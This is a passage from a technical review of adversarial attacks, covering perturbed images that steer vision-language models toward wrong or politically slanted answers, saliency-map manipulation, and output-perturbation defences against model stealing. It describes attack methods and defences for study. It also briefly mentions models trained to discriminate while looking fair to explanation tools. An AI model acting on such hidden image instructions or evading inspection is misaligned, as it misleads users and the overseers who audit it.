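The perturbations are also visible to someone who looks closely, especially in high-resolution pictures. Lowering the budget helps hide them but weakens the attack. In the celebrity test, the chosen name almost never appeared at 4/255, and it appeared much more often at 16/255 than at 8/255. The watch attack worked at 4/255, probably because a model only had to rate one product below another that was nearly as good, rather than recognise a particular face.

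The researchers picked the images by hand, so the demonstrations show what a careful attacker can achieve, not how often a random attempt would work. A real attacker can also choose the images, and can test many versions through a private account before posting the one that works. The researchers measured the models' answers but did not ask any users whether they noticed the noise or believed the reply, so the study does not show how people respond. The researchers reported their findings to xAI, which runs Grok, in February 2026 and say they received no response.

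### Answers about the right picture with a chosen slant

A user who asks about a chart of a share price will notice if the model talks about a cat, so an attacker may want to keep the answer on topic. In *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked for perturbations that change an answer's tone or viewpoint but not its subject. They got the open model LLaVA to describe such a chart optimistically with one perturbation and pessimistically with another.

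The attack works because the language model receives an image's features in the same form as the embeddings of a text prompt. A suitable image can therefore act like a hidden instruction, including one that no ordinary text would express. To find such an image, Zhang and colleagues did the following:

1. They had ChatGPT write 100 questions about a picture, such as a user might ask.
2. They had ChatGPT answer each question with the desired slant, for example positively.
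3. They used PGD to find a perturbation that makes the victim model likely to give these answers, by minimising

$$\sum_i L\left(\theta(p_i, x + \delta),\ y_i\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\theta$ is the victim model, $p_i$ is a question and $y_i$ is the slanted answer to it.

They used 40 of the questions for the search and the other 60 for testing. The variety of questions matters because the attacker doesn't know what the user will ask. An attack trained on one fixed reply produces that reply whatever the question. This is enough for an attacker trying to jailbreak a model, but it would alert an innocent user.

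The table shows the share of answers with the desired property for three open models, using 15 pictures and a budget of 32/255. In each cell, the first figure is for the clean picture, the second is for the perturbed one, and the bracketed figure is for a clean picture with the instruction written in the prompt.

| Desired property | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive tone | 18%, 44% (61%) | 13%, 41% (68%) | 11%, 43% (36%) |
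| Negative tone | 16%, 33% (16%) | 3%, 5% (25%) | 26%, 18% (2%) |
| Republican slant | 0%, 45% (22%) | 0%, 18% (27%) | 0%, 27% (13%) |
| Democratic slant | 0%, 38% (15%) | 0%, 15% (37%) | 0%, 37% (10%) |
| Advertisement for an investment | 0%, 51% (36%) | 0%, 33% (9%) | 0%, 49% (1%) |
| Link chosen by the attacker | 0%, 22% (11%) | 0%, 25% (9%) | 0%, 31% (1%) |

The perturbation often worked better than the written instruction. LLaVA almost never answered in Spanish when told to, but it did for 21% of questions about a picture perturbed to produce Spanish answers. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models' later training on image descriptions suppressed some abilities of the underlying language model, and that the perturbation recovers them. These models were poor at following instructions, so the comparison is weak evidence about newer ones.

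ChatGPT judged about 96% of the answers relevant to both the question and the picture, compared with none of the answers to images made by an earlier jailbreaking method. The altered pictures had an average structural similarity to the originals of only about 0.35. Zhang and colleagues point out that ordinary edits such as flipping, shifting or blurring give similar scores, but flipping or shifting a picture lowers the score by moving the pixels, without making the picture look damaged. With a budget of 16/255, the positive perturbation produced positive answers 26% of the time on MiniGPT-4, not far above the 18% for clean pictures.

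The attack needs the parameters of a whole vision-language model, and it transfers poorly to commercial systems. Positive perturbations computed on MiniGPT-4 raised the share of positive answers from 13% to 47% on LLaVA, but on GPT-4o that share fell from 28% to 23%. Negative perturbations raised the share of negative answers on GPT-4o only from 5% to 6%. These figures may overstate the attack's success, because Zhang and colleagues saved ten versions of each perturbation during the search and kept the most successful one.

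For now, an attacker who doesn't know which model people use can more reliably make it describe the wrong thing than make it describe the right thing with a slant. This fits the earlier evidence that perturbations transfer more easily when they only have to change an encoder's output, since a slant also depends on what the language model does with that output. A slanted answer would be harder to catch, because the user can't check it by looking at the picture.

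### Whether the perturbation affects people too

In all these attacks, the person sees the picture correctly, and the model's answer misleads them. A perturbation might also influence the person directly. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* by giving people very little time to look at the pictures.

The researchers computed perturbations against ten image classifiers at once, after adding a layer to each that blurs the picture toward its edges, much as the eye does. The perturbations could change each pixel value by up to 32 on the 0-to-255 scale, which is enough for people to notice. Thirty-eight people then saw each picture for 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by flashing patterns that cut short further processing, and pressed a button to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog.

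Noise can cause mistakes simply by hiding details, so as a control, Elsayed and colleagues turned the perturbation upside down before adding it. The flipped version had the same size and texture, but it changed the answers of two test classifiers on fewer than 1.5% of pictures, while the original fooled them on 57% to 89%. People made more mistakes with the original than with the flipped version.

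In a further test, neither of the two answers offered was correct. For example, a participant might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between cat and dog. Participants chose the perturbation's target class more often than they would by chance. Poor picture quality alone can't explain this, and it is the best evidence in the experiment that the perturbation carries some information about the class. The effect was clear when people answered quickly but disappeared when they answered slowly.

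In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report the size of the effect for what appears to be the same data. The error rate was probably between 4 and 9 percentage points higher with the perturbation than with its flipped version. They also gave 50 other people unlimited time to judge the cat and dog images. Their error rate was 13.5% with the perturbation and 8.9% with the control. Some of this difference may be unrelated to the target class, because a perturbation budget of 32 can hide parts of the picture that people need.

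For their main experiments, Veerabadran and colleagues therefore used budgets of 2 to 16 and removed the time limit. Participants saw two versions of the same picture side by side and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. About 390 people took part in each of three experiments:

- Both versions came from a picture of a cat, one perturbed to look more like a cat to the classifiers and one to look less like a cat.
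- Both came from a picture of something else, one perturbed towards "cat" and one with the mirror image of the same perturbation.
- Both came from a picture of something else, one perturbed towards "cat" and one towards another class, such as "truck". Some blocks of questions asked which looked more like a cat, and others which looked more like a truck.

People in the cat-picture experiment might have chosen the sharper version, and people in the mirror-image experiment might have chosen the more distorted one. The cat-or-truck experiment rules out both explanations, because people chose differently between the same two pictures depending on the question.

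Averaged over all budgets, people chose the version that the classifiers favoured about 54% of the time in the first experiment and 56% in the other two. Even at a budget of 2, the rate was reliably above chance. In the cat-or-truck experiment, people made the predicted choice 52% of the time at that budget, while a neural network that was not used to compute the perturbations did so 85.3% of the time.

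These figures are easier to compare if we suppose that the perturbation decides the choice in some trials and the rest are coin tosses. A result of 52% then means the perturbation decided 4% of the choices, and 85.3% means it decided about 71%.

Perturbations from different kinds of network also affect people differently. Veerabadran and colleagues compared a convolutional network with one based on self-attention, the mechanism behind language models. When people had to choose between perturbations from the two, they usually picked those from the self-attention network, whose perturbations tended to follow the edges of objects. This suggests that part of the effect comes from faint changes of shape that people can see.

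### Guessing what the machine saw

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people can work out which wrong label a classifier gave an image. They told participants that a machine had given surprising answers and asked them to guess those answers from a list. They ran eight experiments with about 1,800 participants in total. Five used patterns that a program had built from scratch to get a confident label from a classifier, such as a golden blob labelled "bagel". The other three used perturbed digits, photographs and three-dimensional objects.

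They reported that between 81% and 98% of participants agreed with the machine more often than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that this figure includes anyone who did even slightly better than chance. With 48 labels to choose from, two matches in 48 images were enough. They calculated that about 45% of blindfolded participants would have met this standard. They then used the same data to calculate the share of images on which people and machine agreed.

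| Images and choices | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial patterns, machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Artificial patterns, machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Artificial patterns, 48 labels | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Patterns like television static, 8 images | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Perturbed handwritten digits | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
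| Photographs with a small visible patch | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Perturbed three-dimensional objects | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

The results for digits and three-dimensional objects are the most relevant here because those images still show their original subject. Agreement on them was only 5 to 10 points above chance, and both kinds of perturbation were fairly visible. Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in the famous perturbed panda.

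The choice of labels also affects how often people agree with the classifier. When Dujmović and colleagues offered four random labels for ten of the artificial patterns, people agreed with it 49.8% of the time. When all four labels fitted the pattern's obvious colours and shapes, agreement fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected by chance. People seem to have ruled out labels that didn't fit rather than recognising the object the classifier reported.

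Zhou and Firestone had also suggested that visible noise that fools many accurate systems will tend to look like the target to people. Dujmović and colleagues tested something close to this with 20 patterns that nearly all of ten networks labelled alike. With well-matched labels, a randomly chosen network and a randomly chosen person agreed only about 10% of the time. The suggestion may still hold for some perturbations. When the ETH Zurich researchers optimised random noise to match the phrase "Elon Musk is smoking", the result contained a recognisable figure with a cigarette and fragments of the words.

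### A small bias and a false belief

None of these experiments shows that a small perturbation makes people believe something false. Someone choosing which of two omelette pictures looks more like a cat still knows that both show omelettes. The design makes people answer even when they have no opinion, so a very weak influence can tip the choice. When Veerabadran and colleagues showed people single perturbed pictures and asked what they were, people made few mistakes, even at a budget of 16. Guessing a machine's label is even less like being deceived, because participants knew the label was surprising.

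The attacks on vision-language models can give a person a false belief because the person takes it from the model's answer rather than from the picture. A perturbation that barely changes what people see is ideal for this.

Elsayed et al. and Veerabadran et al. both suggest that someone could make a politician's photograph look more or less trustworthy. A shift of one or two points could matter if millions of people saw the picture. But the experiments measured resemblance to objects and animals, mostly in side-by-side comparisons, and didn't test trust, votes or any other decision outside the laboratory. The larger and better-supported risk at present is that people will accept a model's wrong answer.

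### What might protect users

The easiest precaution is to ask the model to describe the picture in detail, and to read out any text, before asking for advice. A user who has photographed Tylenol and reads a description of Roaccutane will know that something is wrong. The evidence for this is a few examples in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, which also suggests that platforms should show more of a model's reasoning. A description would help less when the user can't tell the two things apart, as with mushrooms, and it would not reveal a slanted answer when the model has identified the picture correctly.

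Asking several models helps only if they make different mistakes. In the celebrity test, four models named the chosen person in 22% to 54% of cases. If their errors were independent, all four would agree on that wrong name only about 2% of the time. But the researchers computed each perturbation once, on CLIP encoders, and it affected every model through similar features. Five of the six models consistently called Roaccutane safe, so a majority vote would have given the same answer. Seven of the eight historical photographs fooled every model at least once in five attempts. Disagreement between models is still a useful warning, and a user who checked because Gemini alone disagreed would have avoided the drug.

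A web search using the same picture is not an independent check on the model's answer. Google's reverse image search returned results about Elon Musk for a perturbed photograph of Donald Trump. For a photograph of a medicine box, typing the printed words into a search engine would be safer, because the perturbation can't change what the user types.

Another option is to alter the picture before the model receives it, or to compare the answers for several altered copies. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the results depended heavily on the alteration and on the attacker. On MiniGPT-4, a positive perturbation produced positive answers 44% of the time. JPEG compression and DiffPure, which cleans the picture with a diffusion model, each reduced this to 23%, close to the 18% for clean pictures. Adding Gaussian noise didn't help, according to the paper's table, which gives 66%, although the text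 describes the attack as blocked.

They then tried a stronger attack that places a visible patch on the picture. JPEG compression reduced its success only from 54% to 52%, while DiffPure still reduced it to 25%. A visible patch would make users suspicious, so this attack does not fully overcome the defence. Such defences work less well against attacks that change the subject of the picture. Jia and colleagues tested six, and most of their attacks still succeeded.

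Zhang and colleagues also compared an image's features with those of its altered copies, since the changes might disrupt a perturbation. For MiniGPT-4, the average cosine similarity was 0.86 for clean images and 0.61 for perturbed ones, a difference that could be used to detect perturbed images. For LLaVA, the averages were 0.45 and 0.40, and the values varied so much that the two groups overlapped. They did not test an attacker who tries to keep the similarity high.

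Models may be able to spot the noise. When the ETH Zurich researchers showed three commercial models a clean portrait beside its perturbed version, the models treated them as pictures of different people, but picked out the manipulated one when asked. Users rarely have the clean version, though, and the study doesn't report how often a model would flag a perturbed picture shown alone, or an ordinary picture that is heavily compressed.

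A provenance record can be a cryptographic signature that a camera attaches to a photograph when taking it. Any later change to the pixels, however small, invalidates the signature, though more elaborate schemes can prove that someone only cropped or resized the picture. The ETH Zurich researchers propose such records as a possible solution but didn't test them. A valid signature would be strong evidence that nobody had edited a news photograph. A missing signature would be weak evidence of editing, because most pictures online have none and a screenshot removes it. An attacker could also print a perturbed picture and photograph it with a signing camera, since some perturbations survive printing. A signature proves even less when a dishonest seller takes the product photograph and controls the camera.

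## Perturbations that change a model's explanation but not its answer

A saliency map is a common tool for explaining why a classifier labelled a scan malignant. It scores how strongly each pixel influenced the output, and usually displays the scores as a heatmap. A doctor might use the map to decide which part of the scan to examine first. An attacker can perturb the scan so that the label stays the same and the probabilities barely change, but the map highlights a different area.

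The simple gradient method rates each pixel by the size of the derivative of the predicted class's score with respect to that pixel. Integrated gradients averages the gradient of that score over images on a straight line from a reference image, such as a black one, to the input. It then multiplies the average, pixel by pixel, by the difference between the input and the reference.

### How a map can change while the score stays the same

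Suppose a network has two inputs and its score is the larger of them. A ReLU network can compute this as $x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. At the point (1.01, 1.00), the score is 1.01 and the gradient is (1, 0), so the map gives all the importance to the first input. If an attacker lowers the first input by 0.01 and raises the second by 0.01, the score stays at 1.01 but the gradient becomes (0, 1), so the map gives all the importance to the second input.

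Integrated gradients has the same weakness here. With (0, 0) as the reference, the input that is larger at the end of the line from the reference is larger all along it and gets all the attribution, so the map changes from (1.01, 0) to (0, 1.01).

A large ReLU network has a vast number of these switching points. The gradient map stays constant between them and jumps at each one, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains.

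### Moving importance away from the original pixels

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, looked for the perturbation within an L-infinity budget that changes the map most without changing the label. Their attack takes small signed steps like PGD, but it follows the gradient of a measure of how much the map has changed. They took 300 steps of 0.5 on the 0-to-255 scale, with budgets of up to 8, and kept the most successful picture that still had its original label. They tried three objectives:

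- The top-k attack lowers the combined score of the $k$ pixels that originally ranked highest.
- The mass-centre attack moves the map's centre of mass as far as possible.
- The targeted attack moves importance to an area that the attacker chooses.

In a picture of a trailer truck, the targeted attack with a budget of 8 moved the highlighted area to a cloud above the truck, but the network still labelled the picture correctly.

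Ghorbani and colleagues ran the first two attacks on 512 ImageNet pictures. For comparison, they also changed each pixel value by 8 in a random direction. For simple gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, this noise alone left less than 30% of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels in the top 1,000. DeepLIFT traces the score backwards through the network by comparing each unit's activity with its activity on a reference picture. Both attacks changed the rankings far more than the noise did, and even a budget of 2 changed the maps significantly. Integrated gradients withstood the attacks best.

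The 30% figure makes the maps seem more fragile than they would look to an analyst. If importance moves to a neighbouring pixel, it counts as a complete miss, even though the heatmap looks the same. Ghorbani and colleagues found that random noise did not change a map's overall shape much, and that the movement of its centre of mass matched people's impressions better. The mass-centre attack moved the centre much further than noise did, so that result is better evidence that an attack could mislead someone.

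They also attacked influence functions, which explain an answer by listing the training images that contributed most to it. For a classifier of roses and sunflowers, after a perturbation of 8, only two of the five most influential images stayed in the top five on average. In one case, the network became more confident that a picture showed a sunflower, but the most influential images changed from sunflowers and yellow petals to pink and red roses.

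### Making the map match a chosen picture

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and made the map imitate any target they liked. Let $h(x)$ be the map for image $x$, $h^t$ the target map and $g(x)$ the network's output. Their attack uses gradient descent to minimise

$$\|h(x + \delta) - h^t\|^2 + \gamma\,\|g(x + \delta) - g(x)\|^2.$$

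The first term penalises any difference between the map and the target, and the second penalises any change in the output. The constant $\gamma$ sets their relative weight.

The experiment tested six explanation methods on 100 pictures each, using the explanation map of another randomly chosen picture as the target. The manipulated maps closely resembled their targets, so a picture of a dog could get the map of a cat. The network, VGG-16, still gave every picture its original label, and the median change in its output was about 0.001. In one demonstration, the map spelled out a message that the explanation had been manipulated. Three other network designs gave comparable results. The perturbed pictures looked very similar to the originals, but the attack has no fixed $\varepsilon$, so its success can't be compared directly with results at a budget of 8.

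To change the map, the attacker needs to know how the gradient changes as the image changes, which is the network's second derivative. For a ReLU network, the second derivative is zero almost everywhere. In the two-input example, any tiny change to the input (1.01, 1.00) leaves the gradient at (1, 0), so the attacker can't tell which direction leads to a different map.

Dombrowski and colleagues therefore replace each ReLU during the search with a smooth approximation called softplus,

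$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(x) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(1 + e^{\beta x}\right),$$

which is closer to ReLU the larger $\beta$ is. With $\beta = 100$, the gradient at (1.01, 1.00) becomes (0.73, 0.27), and raising the second input by 0.001 moves about 0.02 of the importance to it. The attacker can now see which way to go. After the search, they test the finished picture on the original ReLU network. Ghorbani and colleagues used the same replacement.

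### Why curvature limits the attack

All images with the same score form a surface, and the gradient at each point is perpendicular to that surface. An attacker who must not change the score has to move along the surface, so the gradient can turn only as fast as the surface bends. Moving by 0.1 turns the gradient by about half a degree on a sphere with a radius of 10, and by 57 degrees on a sphere with a radius of 0.1.

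Dombrowski and colleagues proved a bound for softplus networks whose gradient doesn't get too close to zero. If $h$ is the gradient scaled to length 1, then for two points $p$ and $q$ on the surface,

$$\|h(p) - h(q)\| \le |\lambda_{\max}|\,d(p, q) \le \beta C\,d(p, q).$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the greatest curvature nearby, $d(p, q)$ is the distance along the surface, and $C$ depends on the network's weights. In the two-input ReLU example, the surface has a right-angled corner. The path along it from (1.01, 1.00) to (1.00, 1.01) is only 0.02 long, but the gradient turns by 90 degrees at the corner, where the curvature is infinite. Softplus rounds off the corner, and a smaller $\beta$ makes it rounder.

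The theorem shows that low curvature protects a map from manipulation, but not that high curvature always makes a map easy to manipulate. It covers only the gradient method. The attack also worked on methods that pass relevance backwards through the layers by other rules, and Dombrowski and colleagues expect similar theorems to hold for those methods.

Ghorbani and colleagues also blame non-linearity, along with the number of inputs. They consider a network with a single unit, $S = g(w \cdot x)$, and show that a perturbation of $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$ changes the gradient by a proportion that grows with the number of inputs. But that proportion is the same for every pixel, and they rescale each map so that its scores add up to 1, so this network's map wouldn't change. An attacker can rearrange a map only if the network has several units, and has to change how much each contributes.

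### Smoothing the map

The bound shrinks as $\beta$ decreases, so Dombrowski and colleagues propose computing the map on a copy of the network that replaces ReLU with softplus, using a $\beta$ of about 1. The original network still gives the answers. In the two-input example with $\beta = 1$, the perturbation changes the map only from (0.5025, 0.4975) to (0.4975, 0.5025).

An older method, SmoothGrad, averages the maps from several copies of the image, each with random noise added. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that SmoothGrad and softplus are equivalent for a one-layer network if the noise has a suitable distribution. On deeper networks, the two methods produce similar-looking maps, but SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50 passes through the network, while softplus needs only one.

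Both methods recovered the original map from manipulated pictures. They also helped when the attack targeted the smoothed map directly, as the manipulated maps resembled their targets less and the perturbations were usually at least as large as before.

*Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues, 2020) proves a guarantee for SmoothGrad on any network with bounded output. If the output never exceeds $F$ in size and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, a perturbation with L2 norm $r$ changes the map by at most $2Fr/\sigma^2$. This guarantee is weak for realistic perturbations. With an output between 0 and 1 and noise of 0.1 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale, the bound is $200r$. But a SmoothGrad map then has an L2 norm of at most about 8, so two maps can never differ by more than about 16, and the bound adds no information once $r$ exceeds about 0.08. A budget of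 8/255 on a 224-by-224 picture allows an $r$ of about 12. The practical case for SmoothGrad therefore depends on the experiments.

Wang and colleagues also made maps more stable by penalising curvature during training, which requires retraining the network.

### Whether one perturbation changes several kinds of map

Attacking simple gradient explanations takes much less computation than attacking integrated gradients or SmoothGrad, so an attacker would benefit if perturbations made for simple gradients also worked on the other methods. Wang and colleagues tested this on 200 ImageNet pictures. Perturbations computed for the simple gradient map also changed the integrated gradients map, but they changed smoothed maps less. They transferred less well on networks trained to have low curvature.

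*Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (2018) studied the reverse attack, which changes the model's answer but keeps its explanation map. An analyst could often recognise ordinary PGD examples because their maps looked wrong. The new attack kept the maps similar to the originals while producing the attacker's chosen wrong label for 96% to 100% of pictures. It transferred little between explanation methods, so a picture whose map looked normal under one method often had an abnormal map under another.

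The two results are compatible. Simple and integrated gradients both depend on the network's gradient, while the 2018 study included methods that work differently, such as blocking parts of the picture or training a second network to predict the map. Keeping a map intact is also harder than disrupting it, much as targeted attacks transfer less easily than untargeted ones. An analyst who compares maps from unrelated methods should therefore be harder to mislead, unless the attacker searches for a perturbation that works against all of them.

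Transfer between models is less well established. In *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, Babadi and Karimipour (2026) attacked heatmaps of three CLIP models. The heatmaps show how well each patch of a picture matches a piece of text. Babadi and Karimipour compared the highest-scoring patches in the original and new maps, dividing the number of patches in both sets by the number in either set. This overlap was 0.44 to 0.58 on the model they attacked and 0.59 to 0.86 on the other two. Even at 0.44, the two maps share about 61% of their top patches, and at 0.86 they share about 92%, so some of the perturbations hardly transferred.

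It is also unclear how much of the change comes from targeting the heatmap. When Babadi and Karimipour removed that part of the objective, the overlap was 0.72, lower than the 0.79 for the full attack. Yet their text says this version barely changed the heatmap. They also show example pictures in which heatmaps from three other explanation methods changed. But they note that these methods give diffuse, unreliable heatmaps for CLIP even on clean pictures, so the examples are weak evidence that the attack transfers to other methods.

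### Whether the model's reasons changed

Ghorbani and colleagues think their attacks reveal fragility in the network rather than a fault in saliency methods. A gradient map measures how the score responds to tiny changes at one image. If the map differs at a nearby image, the network's response really is different there.

This is correct for the two-input example, but it doesn't settle what an analyst should conclude. The network outputs the larger of its two inputs, so at (1.01, 1.00) a tiny change affects the score only if it is made to the first input. Setting that input to zero, though, lowers the score only from 1.01 to 1.00, because the network then outputs the second input. After the perturbation, the same is true with the inputs exchanged. An analyst who took the map to mean that the network needed the first input would have been wrong even before the attack.

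The smoothing results suggest that something similar happens in real networks. If a perturbation had made VGG-16 rely on a different part of the picture, a smoothed map should have shown the new part, but it showed the original one. The effect of random noise also supports this, since the basis for a network's answer is unlikely to change each time someone adds faint noise to a picture.

Neither argument is conclusive, because a smoothed map describes a different function from the one that gave the answer. Wang and colleagues proved that a SmoothGrad map is exactly the gradient map of a blurred version of the network. In the two-input example, the softplus copy with $\beta = 1$ gives a score of 1.70, compared with 1.01 for the original. An analyst who wants to know which areas matter across many similar pictures may prefer the smoothed map, but it can miss a real sensitivity to small changes.

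Gradient maps contain information about the network. Adversarially trained networks have sparser maps that people find easier to interpret, and *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) offers a mathematical reason. Adversarial training in effect penalises the sum of the absolute gradient entries, which pushes many of them towards zero. An ordinary network's map therefore looks noisy at least partly because of the network itself. But this evidence comes from comparing networks, so it doesn't show whether one network's reasons differ between a picture and its perturbed copy.

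*DiffGradCAM* (2025) criticises class activation maps, a family of heatmaps built from a network's internal features, because they usually explain a single logit. A perturbation can raise the logit of a wrong class without changing the answer, and a map of the correct class's logit may not show it. Adding the same image-dependent amount to every logit changes no probabilities, but it can completely change the gradient of a single logit, so two networks that always give identical answers could have different maps. A map of the difference between two logits avoids this second problem. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, developers can also train a model that discriminates but looks fair when examined with common explanation tools.

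The CLIP heatmaps are another case where the explanation method seems to be at fault. CLIP's answer comes from one summary vector for the whole picture, while the heatmap uses separate features for each patch. Babadi and Karimipour pushed the patch features towards words such as "ground" while trying to keep the summary vector's answer the same. To the extent that this works, the map changes because it measures something other than what determines the answer.

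An analyst can test the two possibilities for a given manipulated picture by covering the area each map highlights, one at a time, and measuring how far the score falls. If the score falls more when the original area is covered, the new map is misleading, but if it falls more for the new area, the network has come to rely on that area. Covering any part of a picture can disturb a network, so the analyst should also cover random areas of the same size for comparison.

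## Altering a model's outputs to mislead those who copy or probe it

A model's owner can try to mislead two kinds of attacker by perturbing the probabilities the model returns. One kind trains a copy of the model on these probabilities, and the other uses them to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. The owner usually can't tell either kind from an ordinary customer, so everyone receives altered outputs. The alterations therefore need to hurt an attacker much more than a customer.

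### The two threats

A thief copies a model the way an attacker builds a surrogate, by training on the victim's answers, but the thief may want the copy itself, to use for free or sell access to. Queries are cheap, at about $1 to $10 per 1,000 for image classification, according to *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations* (Lee, Edwards and colleagues, 2018).

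The thief doesn't need the owner's training images either. In *Prediction Poisoning*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) tested an attack called Knockoff Nets, which can query a model with photographs unrelated to the owner's data. After 50,000 queries, the copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier reached 78.7% accuracy, compared with 92.0% for the original. The copy of a classifier for Caltech256, a set of pictures of 256 kinds of object, reached 74.6%, compared with 80.0%.

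The second threat, membership inference, works because classifiers tend to be more confident about records they were trained on. In *MemGuard*, Jia, Salem and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier on records of the places people had visited. It classified every training record correctly but only 60.32% of new ones. An attacker can train a similar "shadow" classifier on other data, then train an attack classifier to detect how the shadow classifier's probabilities differ between training records and new ones. On a test set in which half the records came from the training data, three standard attacks were right 73.0% to 81.1% of the time. If a hospital trained the classifier on patients with a certain disease, learning that someone was in the data would reveal their diagnosis.

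### Misleading probabilities under the right label

Lee and colleagues proposed changing the probabilities but keeping the most likely class on top. If $y_j$ is the model's probability for class $j$, the service returns

$$\hat y_j = \alpha\left(y_j - \beta\left(s(\gamma\, s^{-1}(y_j)) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right),$$

where $s(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid function and $s^{-1}$ is its inverse. The constant $\beta$ sets the size of the change, $\gamma$ sets its shape, and $\alpha$ makes the results add up to 1. The formula lowers probabilities above one half and raises those below it.

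Suppose a classifier gives a picture probabilities of 0.94 for "cat", 0.04 for "dog" and 0.02 for "fox". With $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.2$, the service returns about 0.67, 0.16 and 0.17. The answer is still "cat", but "fox" now ranks above "dog". A thief can't simply reverse the formula, because two different true probabilities can produce the same altered value.

Lee and colleagues tested this on six datasets with 19,200 queries. The defence reduced the copy's agreement with the original model from 93% to 68% on MNIST and from 82% to 40% on CIFAR-10. They report that the copy was at least 20% less accurate, but this is partly because they searched for settings that would cause a drop of that size. The accuracy of the owner's model stayed at 99% on MNIST and fell from 75% to 73% on CIFAR-10. However, the defended CIFAR-10 model gave the same label as the original on only 85% of images,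 so the method doesn't always preserve the label when no class clearly dominates.

### Choosing the output that misdirects training

Orekondy and colleagues chose the altered output by its effect on the thief's training. Let $G$ be a matrix with one row per class, which holds the gradient of the log-probability of that class with respect to the copy's parameters. If the thief trains on the true output $y$, the parameters move in the direction $G^T y$. If the owner returns $\tilde y$ instead, they move in the direction $G^T \tilde y$. Prediction poisoning looks for the output that turns this direction the most:

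$$\max_{\tilde y}\ \left\|\frac{G^T \tilde y}{\|G^T \tilde y\|_2} - \frac{G^T y}{\|G^T y\|_2}\right\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|y - \tilde y\|_1 \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\tilde y$ must still be a probability distribution. The objective equals $2(1 - \cos\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two directions. The budget $\varepsilon$ limits the total change to the probabilities (the L1 distance), which can't exceed 2.

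The owner doesn't have the thief's network, so the owner computes $G$ on a surrogate and relies on the result carrying over. An untrained network with fixed random parameters worked best as the surrogate. For each class, the owner then calculates how far the gradient would turn if that class had a probability of 1. The owner mixes the output that turns the gradient most with the true output, up to the limit on how much the output may change.

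In the cat example, suppose that shifting probability to "fox" changes the gradient's direction most. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the owner returns about 0.70 for "cat", 0.03 for "dog" and 0.27 for "fox". With $\varepsilon = 1$, "fox" gets 0.52 and "cat" 0.46, so the customer gets the wrong answer. Orekondy and colleagues also tested a version that doesn't allow the top label to change.

Without that restriction, the defence lowered the accuracy of an MNIST copy made with Knockoff Nets from 99.1% to 69.8%, while the owner's model lost less than 1% in accuracy. On a dataset of 200 bird species, the copy's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 41.9%, and the owner's model lost 2%. Choosing the extreme output at random worked poorly, so the gradient information matters.

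The defence slows the copy's training more than it reverses it. In a test on CIFAR-10 in which the owner knew the copy's exact parameters, budgets just below 1 turned the gradient by an average of about 25 degrees. Only the largest possible budget turned it by more than 90 degrees on average, which made the copy's loss rise. Instead of trying extreme outputs, *How to Steer Your Adversary* (2022) later used an algorithm that provably finds the best output for a similar objective.

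### Wrong answers for unfamiliar inputs

Prediction poisoning alters every answer, including those to honest customers. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, noticed that thieves without access to suitable data send inputs unlike the owner's training data, and that the classifier is usually less confident about these. Their defence gives wrong answers mainly to such inputs:

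1. During training, the owner also shows the classifier unrelated images and teaches it to give all classes equal probability on them. This makes low confidence a better sign of an unfamiliar input.
2. The owner trains a second network, the misinformation model $\hat f$, to give wrong answers.
3. For each query, the service returns a mixture of the two networks' outputs:

$$y' = (1 - \alpha) f(x) + \alpha \hat f(x), \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\nu(y_{\max} - \tau)}}.$$

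Here $y_{\max}$ is the real classifier's highest probability, $\tau$ is a threshold, and $\nu$ is 1,000. The formula acts almost as a switch. With a threshold of 0.9, an input with a top probability of 0.91 gets the real answer, while one with 0.89 gets the misinformation.

Kariyappa and Qureshi report that this lowered the copy's accuracy by up to 40% while lowering the accuracy of the owner's model by less than 0.5%. On Flowers-17, a dataset of 17 kinds of flower, the copy reached only 14.3% accuracy, compared with 63.6% under prediction poisoning. But in that comparison, each defence lowered the accuracy of the owner's model from 98.2% to about 91%, a much larger loss than 0.5%. *Black-Box Dissector* (2021) shows the same trade-off on CIFAR-10, where raising the threshold lowered the defended model's accuracy from 91.23% to 85.14%.

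The advantage over prediction poisoning comes partly from the separate misinformation model. A poisoned output mixes in the true one, so it still contains information about the right answer. When Kariyappa and Qureshi increased the poisoning until the owner's accuracy fell to zero, the MNIST and Flowers-17 copies still reached almost 50% accuracy. Their own defence is also much faster, since it needs less than twice the computation of an undefended model and no gradients at query time.

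### Copying from labels alone

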